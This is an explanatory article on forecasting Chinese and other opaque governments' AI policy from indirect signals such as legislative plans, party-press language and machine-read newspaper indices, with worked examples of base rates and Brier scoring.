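# Forecasting the AI policy of opaque governments from indirect signals

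## What outsiders can see, and how a forecast is scored

Forecasting the AI policy of an opaque government means estimating what that government will do about artificial intelligence when outsiders cannot watch it decide. Most such work concerns China, where a small change in a government list shows the difficulty. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft Artificial Intelligence Law in its legislative work plan, the yearly list of laws it intends to prepare or submit. The 2024 plan had the same entry, but in May 2025 the entry was gone. *China's AI Law* (2025), an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that a vaguer promise to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI" had replaced it.

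An outsider could have read the new wording in several ways. Zhang Linghan, a Beijing law professor prominent in the debate over AI rules, argued that it reflected a broader legislative strategy, not a loss of urgency. Trivium China, a consultancy, noted in *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) that the law had not moved up in priority. A reader who knew only the three lists could as easily have concluded that Beijing had quietly dropped the idea.

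People had already misread the original entry. The State Council had put the AI law among the items to *prepare* for submission, a weaker category than the bills to submit. But *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023), in the Party-owned Global Times, said the draft would go to the legislature that year. Caixin Global's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) made the distinction the same day. The official English summary from China's State Council (2023) counted 17 draft laws for deliberation and did not mention AI. No draft reached the legislature in 2023, and China still had no national AI law in November 2026.

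### Opaque governments and indirect signals

An opaque government closes its deliberations on a policy to outsiders, who must infer its intentions. An indirect signal is an observable act or text that is evidence of a coming policy without announcing it. The vanished entry is one such signal, and the order in which agencies sign a rule is another. Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, signed China's 2023 rules on generative AI second, ahead of five other bodies, and that signature order is a partial measure of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. Outsiders inferred from the signatures that the NDRC had gained influence over AI policy, though nobody had announced it.

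How much outsiders can see depends on the decision as well as the government. The United States has open hearings and a free press, yet some of its AI policy is hidden from the public. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities...*, a briefing on planned talks between Washington and Beijing about AI safety, describes an executive order of June 2026 that set up a classified benchmark for deciding when a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Officials also reportedly told the government's main model-testing centre to pause publication of its evaluations. In China, when the internet regulator put out a draft rule on generative AI in April 2023, Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, so a good part of the argument took place in public.

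China supplies most of the evidence because it publishes so much. Its agencies issue plans, drafts, standards and lists of signatories, and translators often publish them in English within days. A government that published nothing would be more opaque, and forecasters would also learn less from it because they would have few signals to check against what followed.

### Who makes Chinese AI policy

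The leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, meaning Xi Jinping, the small Politburo Standing Committee around him, and the larger Central Committee, stands above the state. Even the legislature's five-year plan needs the central leadership's approval (NPC Observer, 2023). But Xi does not necessarily write the rules. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) found no sign that Xi had managed AI regulation in detail, the way he managed the crackdown on private tutoring. Xi's 2018 speech calling for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable gave officials a direction and left them to work out the details.

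The Party stands above the State Council, which directs the ministries, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPCSC), which passes most laws. The most important agency for AI so far is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and public-facing AI services. According to Sheehan, the CAC gets a topic onto the leadership's agenda, writes the draft (often with scholars from other ministries' think tanks), and then brings in other agencies as co-signatories. The CAC is closely tied to the Party, since a Party commission on cyberspace oversees it and its director is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department.

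Several ministries hold a share:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards.
- The NDRC handles planning and investment.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology handles research.
- The Ministry of Public Security polices networks and cybercrime.
- The State Administration for Market Regulation deals with competition and pricing.
- The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad but, in Asia Society's account, cannot direct the others.

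These bodies compete. A draft from the CAC is good evidence of what the CAC wants but weaker evidence of what the government will do, because other agencies still have to sign it.

Sheehan pictures the process as a funnel with four layers: events in the world, the ideology of Xi and the Party, a "world of ideas" where scholars, companies and journalists argue, and the bureaucracy that writes the text. Outsiders can follow the scholars' arguments fairly well, but they see little of the bureaucracy's work until a draft comes out, and sometimes there is no draft. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) describes the CAC's first cybersecurity review, opened abruptly in July 2021 against the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after DiDi's share sale in New York. The CAC cited unspecified risks.

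### The ladder from speech to law

Chinese policy documents differ greatly in legal force, and many misreadings come from mistaking one kind for another. The National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) deals separately with laws, administrative regulations and the rules of individual departments. Texts that guide officials or prepare for later rules rank below these.

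| Rung | Who issues it | Does it bind companies? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech or Party document | Party leadership | No; it directs officials | Xi's 2018 speech on controllable AI |
| Plan | State Council or ministries | No; it sets tasks for government | New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 |
| Standard | Technical committees such as TC260, which works with the CAC | Usually not; some are mandatory | Basic security requirements for generative AI |
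| Draft for comment | The agency writing the rule | No | CAC draft on generative AI, April 2023 |
| Departmental measure | One or more agencies | Yes | Interim measures on generative AI, July 2023 |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Yes; outranks departmental measures | Regulation on the protection of minors online |
| Law | National People's Congress or NPCSC | Yes; outranks all of the above | Cybersecurity Law |

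Most binding AI policy in China so far consists of departmental measures. In April 2026, for example, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI services that imitate human companions, according to a University of Cologne blog. The law determines which agencies can issue such rules, and NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) reported that a bill to amend the Legislation Law would widen that group. At the level of national statute, change has come through amendments to existing laws, such as the one covered in China Daily's *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (2025).

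Technical standards formally bind few companies, but they can still matter in practice. The generative AI rules of 2023, for example, were hard to comply with until TC260 specified what developers should do. China had nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). A forecaster who watches only for laws would miss a good deal of policy.

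### Base rates and likelihood ratios

A base rate is how often events of a given kind happen, which gives a forecaster a starting probability before considering the details of a case. The law firm ADVANT Nctm (2026) checked the status of the 16 draft laws that China's 2025 work plan scheduled for submission to the NPCSC. About a year later, four were still pending and 12 had passed or been otherwise completed. That gives a base rate of 12/16, or 75 percent, for a scheduled bill. The true rate could be quite different, because this is one year's data and "otherwise completed" is a loose category.

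The bigger danger is using a base rate from the wrong class of event. The AI law was never a scheduled bill, only a preparatory item, and those fare much worse. NPC Observer's *March 2025* (2025) says that similar "backup projects" on the legislature's own agenda will most likely not come up for review that year. Anyone who gave the AI law a 75 percent chance in 2023 because it was on the list would have applied the rate for scheduled bills to a preparatory item.

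A likelihood ratio then says how far a signal should move the starting figure. It is the probability of seeing the signal if the policy is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if the policy is not. The rule for using it is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p).

This example uses invented numbers to show how the vanished entry should change a forecast. Before the 2025 list appeared, an analyst gave a 20 percent chance that an AI law would pass within three years, which is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If entries vanish from the list in 30 percent of cases where the law passes in time and 60 percent of cases where it does not, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The posterior odds are then 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the probability falls to 0.125/1.125, or about 11 percent. This is a meaningful drop, but it is far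 from proof that Beijing had given up on the law.

Zhang defended the new wording partly by citing precedents. The Stamp Tax Law and a revision of the Company Law had also dropped off yearly plans and later passed. These cases help with the top half of the ratio, because they show that a law can disappear from the plans and still pass. The bottom half is how often entries disappear when the law never passes, and a list of passed laws contains no such cases. If entries disappear equally often either way, the ratio is 1 and a disappearance gives no information about whether the law is coming.

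### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives 70 percent to each of 20 events and 14 of them happen, the forecasts are well calibrated. If only 10 happen, the forecaster was overconfident. Testing calibration requires many forecasts, because a 70 percent forecast is compatible with either outcome of a single event.

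A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events will happen. Giving 75 percent to each of the 16 bills would have been perfectly calibrated, but it would not have identified the four that stalled. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. For yes/no questions, it is the mean of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and forecasting 50 percent for every question scores 0.25.

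Giving each of the 16 bills a 75 percent chance scores (12 × 0.25² + 4 × 0.75²)/16, or about 0.19. Treating the list as certain and giving every bill 100 percent scores 4/16 = 0.25, the same as giving every bill 50 percent. A forecaster who gave 90 percent to the bills that went through and 30 percent to those that stalled would score 0.03. The Global Times story, read as a certain forecast that the AI draft would go to the legislature in 2023, scores (1 − 0)² = 1.

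### Why most analysis cannot be scored

The Global Times story at least named an event and a year. To use the formula, somebody has to be able to determine on a known day whether o is 1 or 0. The written conditions for deciding this are the question's resolution criteria. Sheehan wrote in 2023 that China would likely release a national AI law "in the years ahead". That may well turn out to be right, but it gave no deadline after which it could be judged wrong.

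Geopolitechs (2024) came closer. After a speech by an official of the NPCSC's legislative affairs commission in July 2024, the newsletter predicted that no AI law would pass for at least two to three years. The two-year version has come true. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), on a promise to speed up AI legislation, confirmed in November 2026 that there was still no such law. The three-year version stays open until July 2027. The forecast had no probability attached, so it has no Brier score either, and the base rate already strongly favored it because the legislature is slow.

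A forecast needs to define the event as carefully as the date. Some Chinese laws have passed under titles different from those in the plans. The State Council's 2026 plan, as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), does not include an AI law in its "submit" or "prepare" lists, but its preface commits the State Council to faster "comprehensive legislation" on AI. A single statute could satisfy that phrase, and perhaps a bundle of amendments could too. A usable question would ask whether the National People's Congress or the NPCSC will adopt, by 31 December 2027, a single national law whose main subject is AI, under any title. It would also specify in advance that amendments to the Cybersecurity Law do not count.

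Published analysis of closed states seldom takes this form, partly because its purpose is to explain. A Carnegie Endowment paper, for instance, offers a theory of Chinese AI policy: Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is healthy, and loosens it when both are weak. After the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in early 2025, China had strong technology but a poor economy, and the paper concludes that it "could" move towards stronger control. This helps readers think about Chinese policy, but almost any outcome would be consistent with it. "Stronger control" also has no agreed measure, since a government can tighten its labelling rules and ease its licensing in the same month.

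Analysts also have worse reasons to avoid precise forecasts. An analyst who writes "could" never has to publish a correction, and clients mostly pay for an account of what is going on. Even a willing forecaster learns slowly, because a question about a Chinese law may take years to resolve and there are only a few such laws. Studies of forecasters avoid this problem by asking many people many short, dated questions. This favours questions that resolve within months, such as whether a draft rule will be final by a given date.

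## Reading the official press and party language

Outsiders studied closed governments through their newspapers long before they needed to forecast AI policy. The method assumes that a ruling party uses the press it controls to help it govern. A party with millions of officials cannot brief them all in private, so it gives many of their instructions through newspapers and published speeches. If editors printed slogans unconnected to policy, officials would act on the slogans and get the policy wrong. The American political scientist Alexander George, who studied wartime propaganda for the RAND Corporation, held that propaganda "is inescapably related to real policies", a line that Terrazas (2021) quotes in *Propanal*, a US Army thesis on the history of the field. George accepted that parts of a message could mislead, but thought that a message with no link to policy would stop working.

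Leaders aim some of the wording at insiders. Communist parties claim to be united, so their leaders seldom attack one another, or a fellow party, by name. Instead, they attack a stand-in or drop a customary phrase of praise, and trained officials understand the message. This practice is called esoteric communication, and a patient outsider can learn to follow some of it.

### The steps of a reading

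An analyst starts by sorting texts by authority, because only some of them state the leadership's position. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013), a study for the US National Defense University of how Beijing signals that it may use force, sets out the Chinese ranking. In the People's Daily, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, editorials rank highest among the formats still in regular use, followed by articles by an unnamed "commentator". Signed articles and news reports in the same paper do not state the leadership's position. The Foreign Ministry's ranking rises from a remark at a press briefing to a spokesman's statement and then to a statement by the ministry itself. A statement in the name of the government outranks all of these. The source matters more than the vocabulary, since ordinary columnists also write that China cannot "stand idly by".

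The analyst then identifies the formulation (*tifa*), the fixed phrase that officials normally use on the subject, and looks for departures from it. A text's format can also depart from the norm. In August 1999 the People's Daily ran an article on Taiwan under the byline "Observer", a highly authoritative format that had not appeared since the 1960s, and someone new to the paper would have missed its significance.

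Many departures from the usual pattern have routine causes. Several Chinese leaders warned Taiwan against independence in 1991, but they did so in speeches they would have given anyway, for the Party's 70th birthday, National Day and the 80th anniversary of the 1911 Revolution. Translators create other departures, which is a recurring problem with Chinese terms for AI safety. An inference about policy is worth making only after the analyst has ruled out such causes.

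The AI law's disappearance from the State Council's 2025 plan passes the first two steps because it is a real departure and the source ranks fairly high. It does not pass the third, because the precedents Zhang Linghan cited show that it could have had a routine cause.

### George's check against the German record

In February 1941 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated American radio, received money to monitor foreign broadcasts, according to a CIA history of the monitoring service. Its analysts tried to infer Nazi strategy and policy from German radio and newspapers, as George described in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1956). For *Propaganda Analysis* (1959), George reconstructed the analysts' reasoning in 20 case studies and compared their conclusions with German wartime documents, which is rare in this field.

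George confirmed many of the analysts' inferences, but *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, a review of his book released by the CIA, reports the share that were correct only among inferences "that could be scored". The others were too vague to check, or the German records didn't cover them. The method's success rate across all the analysts' inferences could be much lower than the reported share.

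In 1943 German propagandists began to promise retaliation against Britain. British analysts inferred that a new weapon had to exist, reasoning that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would not deliberately mislead Germans about an increase in their country's power. They also reasoned that he would not raise hopes too long before the retaliation began, and took three months as the longest gap he would risk. The weapon was real, and the first V-1 flying bombs fell on London in June 1944. The FCC's analysts also worked from German propaganda but did less well. The British had a theory of what a propagandist could safely promise, and from it they inferred both that the weapon existed and roughly when it would be used.

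The FCC unit's other notable miss concerned North Africa, where the Allies landed in November 1942. British analysts had been briefed to look for German worry about the region, but the Americans had not, so they kept looking for signs of German thinking about a landing across the English Channel. A forecaster who watches the Chinese press only for signs of a comprehensive AI law could similarly miss a shift towards amendments or standards.

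Silence is even harder to interpret. Terrazas describes a mission in which monitors searched German broadcasts for any hint that the Germans expected the Allied landings in Italy. They found none, and the troops met light resistance. This is consistent with the method working, but it doesn't prove that the broadcasts would have contained hints if the Germans had known. An enemy can decide not to prepare its public before it acts, a weakness George also discussed. He concluded cautiously that propaganda analysis could become an objective tool for certain kinds of inference.

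### Chinese troops in Korea and the quarrel with Moscow

After the war the monitoring service, by then called the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS), passed to the CIA. When Chinese troops entered North Korea in October 1950, other American intelligence offices put their number at about 18,000 "volunteers". On 1 November, about two weeks after the troops crossed, FBIS analysts estimated 100,000 or more, possibly several times more. According to Terrazas, they based this solely on a very unusual propaganda campaign inside China. A government has little reason to rouse its whole population over a small volunteer force, so a campaign on that scale was much more likely if the commitment was large. The FBIS estimate proved far closer to the truth than the official one.

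It was a judgement about something that had already happened, which is easier than a forecast. FBIS staff also claimed that their method would have predicted Yugoslavia's 1948 break with Moscow, perhaps several weeks ahead. But they reached this conclusion by rereading the propaganda after they knew about the break. Hints are easier to find once the outcome is known, and the claim doesn't account for how often similar hints appeared when no break followed.

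The CIA's Office of Current Intelligence wanted propaganda analysts to describe only the nature and direction of the propaganda, and called any conclusion beyond that "dangerous" and "hazardous". Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote national intelligence estimates, disagreed and wanted the analysis to continue all the time. A RAND study recommended keeping propaganda analysts apart from political analysts so that their conclusions would count as independent evidence. Agreement between the two groups adds very little if both have read the same cables.

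The most famous Cold War success was detecting the split between China and the Soviet Union. In public the two governments remained allies through the late 1950s. In April 1960 the Chinese Party's journal *Red Flag* marked Lenin's 90th birthday with a long attack on Yugoslav "revisionists", whom it accused of playing down the danger of war with the capitalist powers. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had been saying much the same as the Yugoslavs. Soviet writers in turn condemned unnamed "dogmatists", and at a party congress in October 1961 Khrushchev denounced Albania, a tiny country that had sided with China. Analysts compared the accusations with the public statements of each side's leaders and saw that they matched the unnamed targets much better than the named ones. By 1963 the two parties were attacking each other openly.

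Many Western officials resisted this reading. Some thought the shared ideology and common enemy would outweigh a dispute over doctrine. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961, insisted that Moscow and Beijing had staged the split to deceive the West, and James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, believed him. The texts alone could not refute this, because a staged quarrel would produce the same articles. The harm the quarrel did to both sides showed that it was real. Moscow had pulled its technical experts out of China in 1960, and in 1969 the two armies fought on the border.

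### The ladder of Chinese warnings

Godwin and Miller compiled a list of nine warnings from Chinese statements in several crises, in roughly ascending order of threat. The table shows which of these warnings, or close variants, appear in their accounts of the border crisis with Vietnam, which ended in a Chinese attack on 17 February 1979, and of four Taiwan crises between 1991 and 2004, none of which led to an attack on Taiwan.

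| Rung | Warning | Vietnam, 1978–79 | Taiwan, 1991–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The other side is "playing with fire" | – | 1991, 1999 |
| 2 | China has shown "the greatest restraint and forbearance" | 7 November | – |
| 3 | Do "not turn a deaf ear"; China "cannot stand idly by" | 10 November | 1991; 1995, in a Hong Kong paper only |
| 4 | "How far will you go?" | 10 November | – |
| 5 | "China's forbearance has limits" | 13 and 25 December | 2004, as restraint with "a bottom line" |
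| 6 | The other side will "meet the punishment it deserves" | 25 December | – |
| 7 | Do not complain later of having had no clear warning | 25 December | – |
| 8 | China is "forced to counterattack" | 17 February | – |
| 9 | If attacked, "we will certainly counterattack" | 25 December | – |

The protests came from higher levels as their language grew harsher. Local officials protested about Vietnam in July 1978, a vice foreign minister took up the complaints in August, and the Foreign Ministry issued protests in its own name from late October. The People's Daily published its first editorial on the border on 10 November. Godwin and Miller read that editorial as a warning that Beijing was prepared to use force, and the one of 25 December, 54 days before China attacked, as evidence that Beijing had decided to.

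Both editorials also coincided with public events. Vietnam had just signed a security treaty with the Soviet Union when the November one appeared, and its full-scale assault on Cambodia began around the time of the December one. An analyst who read only the ordinary news would have raised their estimate of the chance of war on both dates, so the wording should be judged only by what it added to that estimate. Godwin and Miller also knew the date of China's attack on Vietnam when they chose the turning points.

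Beijing's ladder of warnings predicts war less reliably than the Vietnam case suggests. Beijing issued such warnings before all four of the major uses of force that Godwin and Miller discuss: Korea in 1950, India in 1962, the Soviet border clashes of 1969 and Vietnam in 1979. It also issued them in five crises that did not lead to war: the four over Taiwan and the American build-up in Vietnam from 1965 to 1968. War therefore followed the warnings in four of nine cases, or 44 percent. Nine hand-picked crises are not a proper sample, and Beijing may have issued milder warnings in many quarrels since forgotten. The figure is most useful as a check against treating the warnings as near proof of war.

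In the summer of 1999 Lee Teng-hui, Taiwan's president, described relations with the mainland as "state-to-state", and Beijing responded with its most intense warnings since the Cold War. The People's Daily published six commentator articles between 7 and 16 September, and senior generals declared the army ready. The warnings almost stopped after President Clinton assured Jiang Zemin, China's leader, that American policy was unchanged, and a bid to seat Taiwan in the United Nations failed. In 1995, by contrast, warnings failed to stop Lee from visiting the United States, and Beijing followed them with military exercises that included firing missiles into the waters off Taiwan's two largest ports.

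These warnings are conditional threats, so a forecast of attack can be wrong because the threat worked and the target backed down. An outsider can't easily tell this from a bluff, and the forecast scores the same either way. A forecaster who gave 90 percent to an attack on Taiwan in September 1999 would have earned a Brier score of 0.81, since no attack came.

In the table, none of the Taiwan warnings quoted in Godwin and Miller's case studies comes from the top four rungs, while the Vietnam warnings reached all four. A phrase such as "forced to counterattack" may therefore be much stronger evidence of a coming attack than "playing with fire". But this inference rests on one war, and the phrase appeared only on the day of the attack. The ladder is also a poor guide to when an attack will come. China protested to India for more than a year before attacking in October 1962, but it threatened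 South Vietnam in early January 1974 and was fighting South Vietnamese forces in the South China Sea by the end of the month.

### A decision for war in Pyongyang

In the best-known recent reading of this kind, *Is Kim Jong Un Preparing for War?*, Carlin and Hecker (2024) wrote on 11 January 2024 that the North Korean leader "has made a strategic decision to go to war". Robert Carlin had analysed North Korea for the CIA and the State Department, and Siegfried Hecker is a nuclear scientist who had visited the country several times. They argued that the war themes in North Korean media since early 2023 went beyond the usual bluster, though they did not know when or how Kim would act.

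At the end of 2023 Kim had told the party leadership that peaceful reunification was no longer possible and that the two Koreas were "two belligerents at war", as DW's *Is North Korea preparing for war in 2024?* (2024) reported. This was a real change, because reunification had been the standard official language for decades. The Cipher Brief lists other signals that Carlin and Hecker combined with this one, including a looser doctrine on the first use of nuclear weapons and a December test of a missile able to reach any target in the United States.

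Their fellow specialists were "reeling", according to the BBC's *Kim Jong Un*. Few of the replies disputed that the language had changed. Cronin's *Is North Korea Getting Ready for War?* objected that Kim had no plausible way to win. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called the case unconvincing, and The National Interest's *Is North Korea Preparing to Start A War?* argued that Kim's recent behaviour pointed away from war with the South. The critics gave more weight than the two authors did to motive and capability, and less to the regime's language.

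A rough calculation shows how strong a signal the warlike language would have had to be to make war likely. North Korea started no full-scale war in the 70 years from 1954 to 2023. A standard rule for events that have never happened adds one imaginary year with a war and one without to the record, which puts the chance for the next year at 1/72, or about 1.4 percent. If such language were ten times as likely before a war as in a year without one, which is a generous assumption, the odds would rise from 1/71 to 10/71, and the probability to about 12 percent. For even odds, it would have to be 71 times as likely. That is hard to believe, because North Korea announced in March 2013 that it had entered "a state of war" with the South, and no war followed.

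No war came in 2024 or 2025 either, but the new wording did signal a change of policy. In October 2024 North Korea blew up roads that linked it to the South, and its state media reported that the constitution now defined the South as a hostile state. That same autumn it sent thousands of troops to fight for Russia against Ukraine. Carlin and Hecker were right that the new wording meant something but, at least for those two years, wrong about what it meant. They gave neither a date nor a probability, so nobody can score their forecast. According to RAND's *Responding to North Korean 2024 War Threats* (2024), South Korean intelligence had forecast "unexpected military and cyber provocations" for 2024, which would come true in almost any year.

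The debate also shows how partial quotation can skew an interpretation. The National Interest's *Has North Korea Really Decided to Go to War?* (2024) quoted Kim as having "no intention of avoiding war", which sounds like a decision to fight. In a speech to the legislature on 15 January, Kim had paired the same sentiment with an assurance that North Korea would not start a war unprovoked. An analyst who keeps only the first half will infer a stronger signal than Kim gave. Analysts can avoid this error by quoting the whole sentence and finding every earlier use of the phrase, including in years when nothing happened. Software can now do much of this searching.

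### Leaders who know that outsiders are reading

Goebbels was mainly addressing Germans, which helped the British analysts, whereas Kim knows that Washington and Seoul study every speech. ISDP (2024), a brief from a Stockholm institute, suggests that North Korea's military displays serve deterrence, coercion and control at home. A threat can serve all three purposes even if the leaders don't plan to act on it. The brief adds that assessments of the risk of war in Korea are nearly always high. *Inferences Based on Soviet Propaganda*, an early Cold War paper released by the CIA, treated propaganda as a clue both to what the leaders think and intend and to its probable impact on the audience. A threat with a large impact may still reveal little about the leaders' plans.

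For AI policy, this favours texts written for a domestic audience. When the State Council changes a phrase in its legislative plan, it mainly needs to reach the ministries that will draft the rules, so it has good reason not to mislead them. A Chinese diplomat's warning about American chip controls is more like the threats over Taiwan. The diplomat wants Washington to change course, so even a sincere warning may be a poor guide to what Beijing does next.

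## Machine reading of newspapers and policy documents

Analysts of the party press disagree about which changes of wording matter, and few keep a full record of past readings to check a new one against. Software applies one rule to every article, so researchers can run it on articles from past decades and count how often its signals came before a policy change. They still have to choose the rule and which policy changes to count.

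### The Policy Change Index

The economists Julian Chan and Weifeng Zhong built the Policy Change Index, the best-known tool of this kind. They assume that the Chinese Communist Party uses the People's Daily to prepare the public for new policies, so a shift in the newspaper's priorities should come before the policy itself. They treat front-page placement as a sign of high priority. *Reading China* (Chan and Zhong 2018) uses 1,910,989 articles published between the newspaper's founding in May 1946 and March 2019, about 11.8 percent of them on the front page.

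The method repeats the same steps for every quarter:

1. Take all articles from the previous five years. Use 60 percent of them to train a neural network to guess whether an article ran on the front page, given its text and a few facts such as its length and the day of the week. Use another 20 percent to tune the network.
2. Test the network on the remaining 20 percent.
3. Test it again on the articles of the new quarter.
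4. Take the difference between the two test scores.

The score is a standard measure called F1. Simple accuracy would not work here, because a network that always answered "not on the front page" would be right about 88 percent of the time. F1 combines precision, the share of the network's front-page guesses that were correct, with recall, the share of real front-page articles that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

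A network that never guesses "front page" finds none of the front-page articles and scores zero. The index for quarter s, with T(s) standing for the five years before it, is then

PCI(s) = |F1(T(s)) − F1(s)|.

If the score were 0.70 on the five-year window and 0.55 on the new quarter, the index would be 0.15. It would also be 0.15 if the new quarter scored 0.85, because the formula ignores the sign. A fall in the score means that the editors have started putting different things on the front page, while a rise means that they used to be inconsistent and have now settled on a consistent line. Chan and Zhong found a rise in early 1993, after years of argument between reformers and conservatives, and a fall in early 2004.

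The index doesn't show which policy is about to change, so Chan and Zhong sampled the articles that the network had misplaced and sorted them by topic. In early 2004, articles about support for farmers, state firms and the social safety net reached the front page unexpectedly often. This fits the "Harmonious Society" programme of Hu Jintao, China's leader at the time, which slowed market reform. The front-page label keeps the researcher's own views out of the measurement, as Chan and Zhong say the index is meant to do, but they sorted the topics by their own judgement and already knew what Hu had gone on to do.

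### How well the index fits the record

To test the index, Chan and Zhong compiled 13 major events from eight well-known works on China's economy and politics. One of them, the founding of the People's Republic in 1949, happened before the index starts, which leaves 12 events in 68 years. They discuss nine of these individually.

| Policy change | Date | What the index did |
|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward | May 1958 | Spiked months earlier |
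| Cultural Revolution | May 1966 | No spike in advance |
| Start of economic reform | December 1978 | Spiked months earlier |
| Tiananmen crackdown and pause in reform | June 1989 | No spike at all |
| Faster market reform | November 1993 | Spiked in the first quarter of 1993 |
| Slower market reform | October 2005 | Spiked in the first quarter of 2004 |
| Economic stimulus package | November 2008 | No spike in advance |
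| Campaign against Western ideas; renewed promise of market reform | April and November 2013 | Spiked in the first quarter of 2013 |

The misses have sensible explanations. Mao planned the Cultural Revolution in secret, the stimulus was a response to a sudden financial crisis, and the newspaper barely mentioned the killings of June 1989. These are also the kinds of decision outsiders would most like to know about in advance.

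Some of the index's leads look weaker on closer inspection. *The “Value” of Propaganda*, by Chan and Zhong, reports a five-quarter lead over Hu's slowdown. Early 2004 to October 2005 is seven quarters, but Hu first used the "Harmonious Society" slogan in September 2004, only two quarters after the spike. The spike of early 1993 came before that November's reform programme but after the Party had publicly endorsed a "socialist market economy" in October 1992, so anyone who followed the news already knew the direction of policy. For the 1978 reforms, the South China Morning Post's *Predicting Beijing’s thinking with the help of artificial intelligence and People’s Daily* reports that the index was high in the years after Mao's death in 1976, but it could have been responding to the change of leader, which had already happened.

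Chan and Zhong also report no major false alarms, but they never define how high the index must go to count as a spike, or how soon a policy change must follow. If a spike succeeds when any of the 12 events follows within seven quarters, the longest gap in the table, then a spike placed at random would succeed 29 percent of the time, because about 79 of the index's 273 quarters meet that condition. Five successes from five spikes would therefore be strong evidence for the index, while five from 17 would be about what chance would produce. Without a threshold for spikes, readers cannot tell which is closer to the index's actual record.

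The choice of events matters as much. The list comes mostly from economic histories and leaves out the one-child policy, which changed more lives than most of the entries. Ten different events might have given a better or worse result. The historical test also uses some information from later years. The network represents each word by numbers that reflect how the newspaper uses it, and those numbers come from the newspaper's text for 1946 to 2017, so the index for 1958 draws on the language of later decades, as Chan and Zhong acknowledge. They have published their code but cannot release the newspaper data, so anyone who wants to replicate the index has to assemble the archive first.

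A forecast published in advance avoids most of these problems. In March 2019, during trade talks between Washington and Beijing, Chan and Zhong's *Will China Fold on Structural Issues?* used their algorithm to argue against the widespread hope that China would make major concessions. It predicted no retreat soon on technology transfer, intellectual property or state subsidies. The talks broke down in May. The limited deal that the two governments signed in January 2020 did not address subsidies but included Chinese promises on the other two subjects. The forecast was right about subsidies and debatable about the rest. It gave no deadline or probability, and it predicted no change, which is usually the safe choice in long negotiations.

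In *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves*, Zhong (2024) says the index "beats the market". He cites the trade talks and a surge of military rhetoric in 2020, a few months before Chinese fighters began crossing the median line of the Taiwan Strait. He does not list the occasions when the index moved and nothing followed.

The index is probably too coarse for AI policy. It measures the priorities of the whole front page, so a CAC rule on chatbots would hardly change it.

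### The Hong Kong crackdown index

In 2019 Chan and Zhong built a companion index to predict whether Beijing would crack down on the large protests in Hong Kong. The protests had begun that June, and many people feared that Beijing would send in troops, as it had in Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989. In *Predicting Authoritarian Crackdowns*, Chan and Zhong (2020) trained a neural network to predict the publication date of each sentence in 155 People's Daily articles about the 1989 protests. The articles ran from 26 April, when the Party took a hard line, to the day of the crackdown. The newspaper's tone hardened fairly steadily over those weeks, so a later predicted date indicated a harsher sentence.

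They then ran the network on 314 articles about the Hong Kong protests. For each day in 2019 they averaged the scores of the harshest sentences in the harshest articles and converted the average into an equivalent date in 1989. The closer that date was to 4 June, the more the coverage resembled what the newspaper had printed just before the killings.

The index peaked at a value of 26 May 1989, nine days before that year's crackdown. It reached that value on 5 August 2019, when Chinese forces held an anti-riot drill near the Hong Kong border, and again on 13 and 14 November. Chan and Zhong describe the index as a proxy for the likelihood of a crackdown and say explicitly that it is not a probability. They do not treat it as a countdown; if it were one, troops would have moved in around 14 August or 22 November.

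The design makes the index hard to interpret. Every article the network learned from came from the 40 days before a massacre, so almost any hostile article about a protest will resemble some point in those 40 days. The reading for Hong Kong's 2014 protests, which ended without troops, never went past 17 May and had dropped to 5 May by the end. This is lower than in 2019, but it would still alarm anyone who took the dates literally. The Policy Change Index home page puts the reading within three weeks of the crackdown throughout 2019, although Chan and Zhong report readings of 8 and 10 May, 27 and 25 days before it.

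Chan and Zhong had only one crackdown to learn from, so they could not check whether a high reading on the index precedes a crackdown. They could check only one case without a crackdown, in 2014. The index may also have added little to ordinary reading, since the political scientist Minxin Pei drew the same parallel from official rhetoric in a newspaper article, *China hinting at Tiananmen-style crackdown in Hong Kong*.

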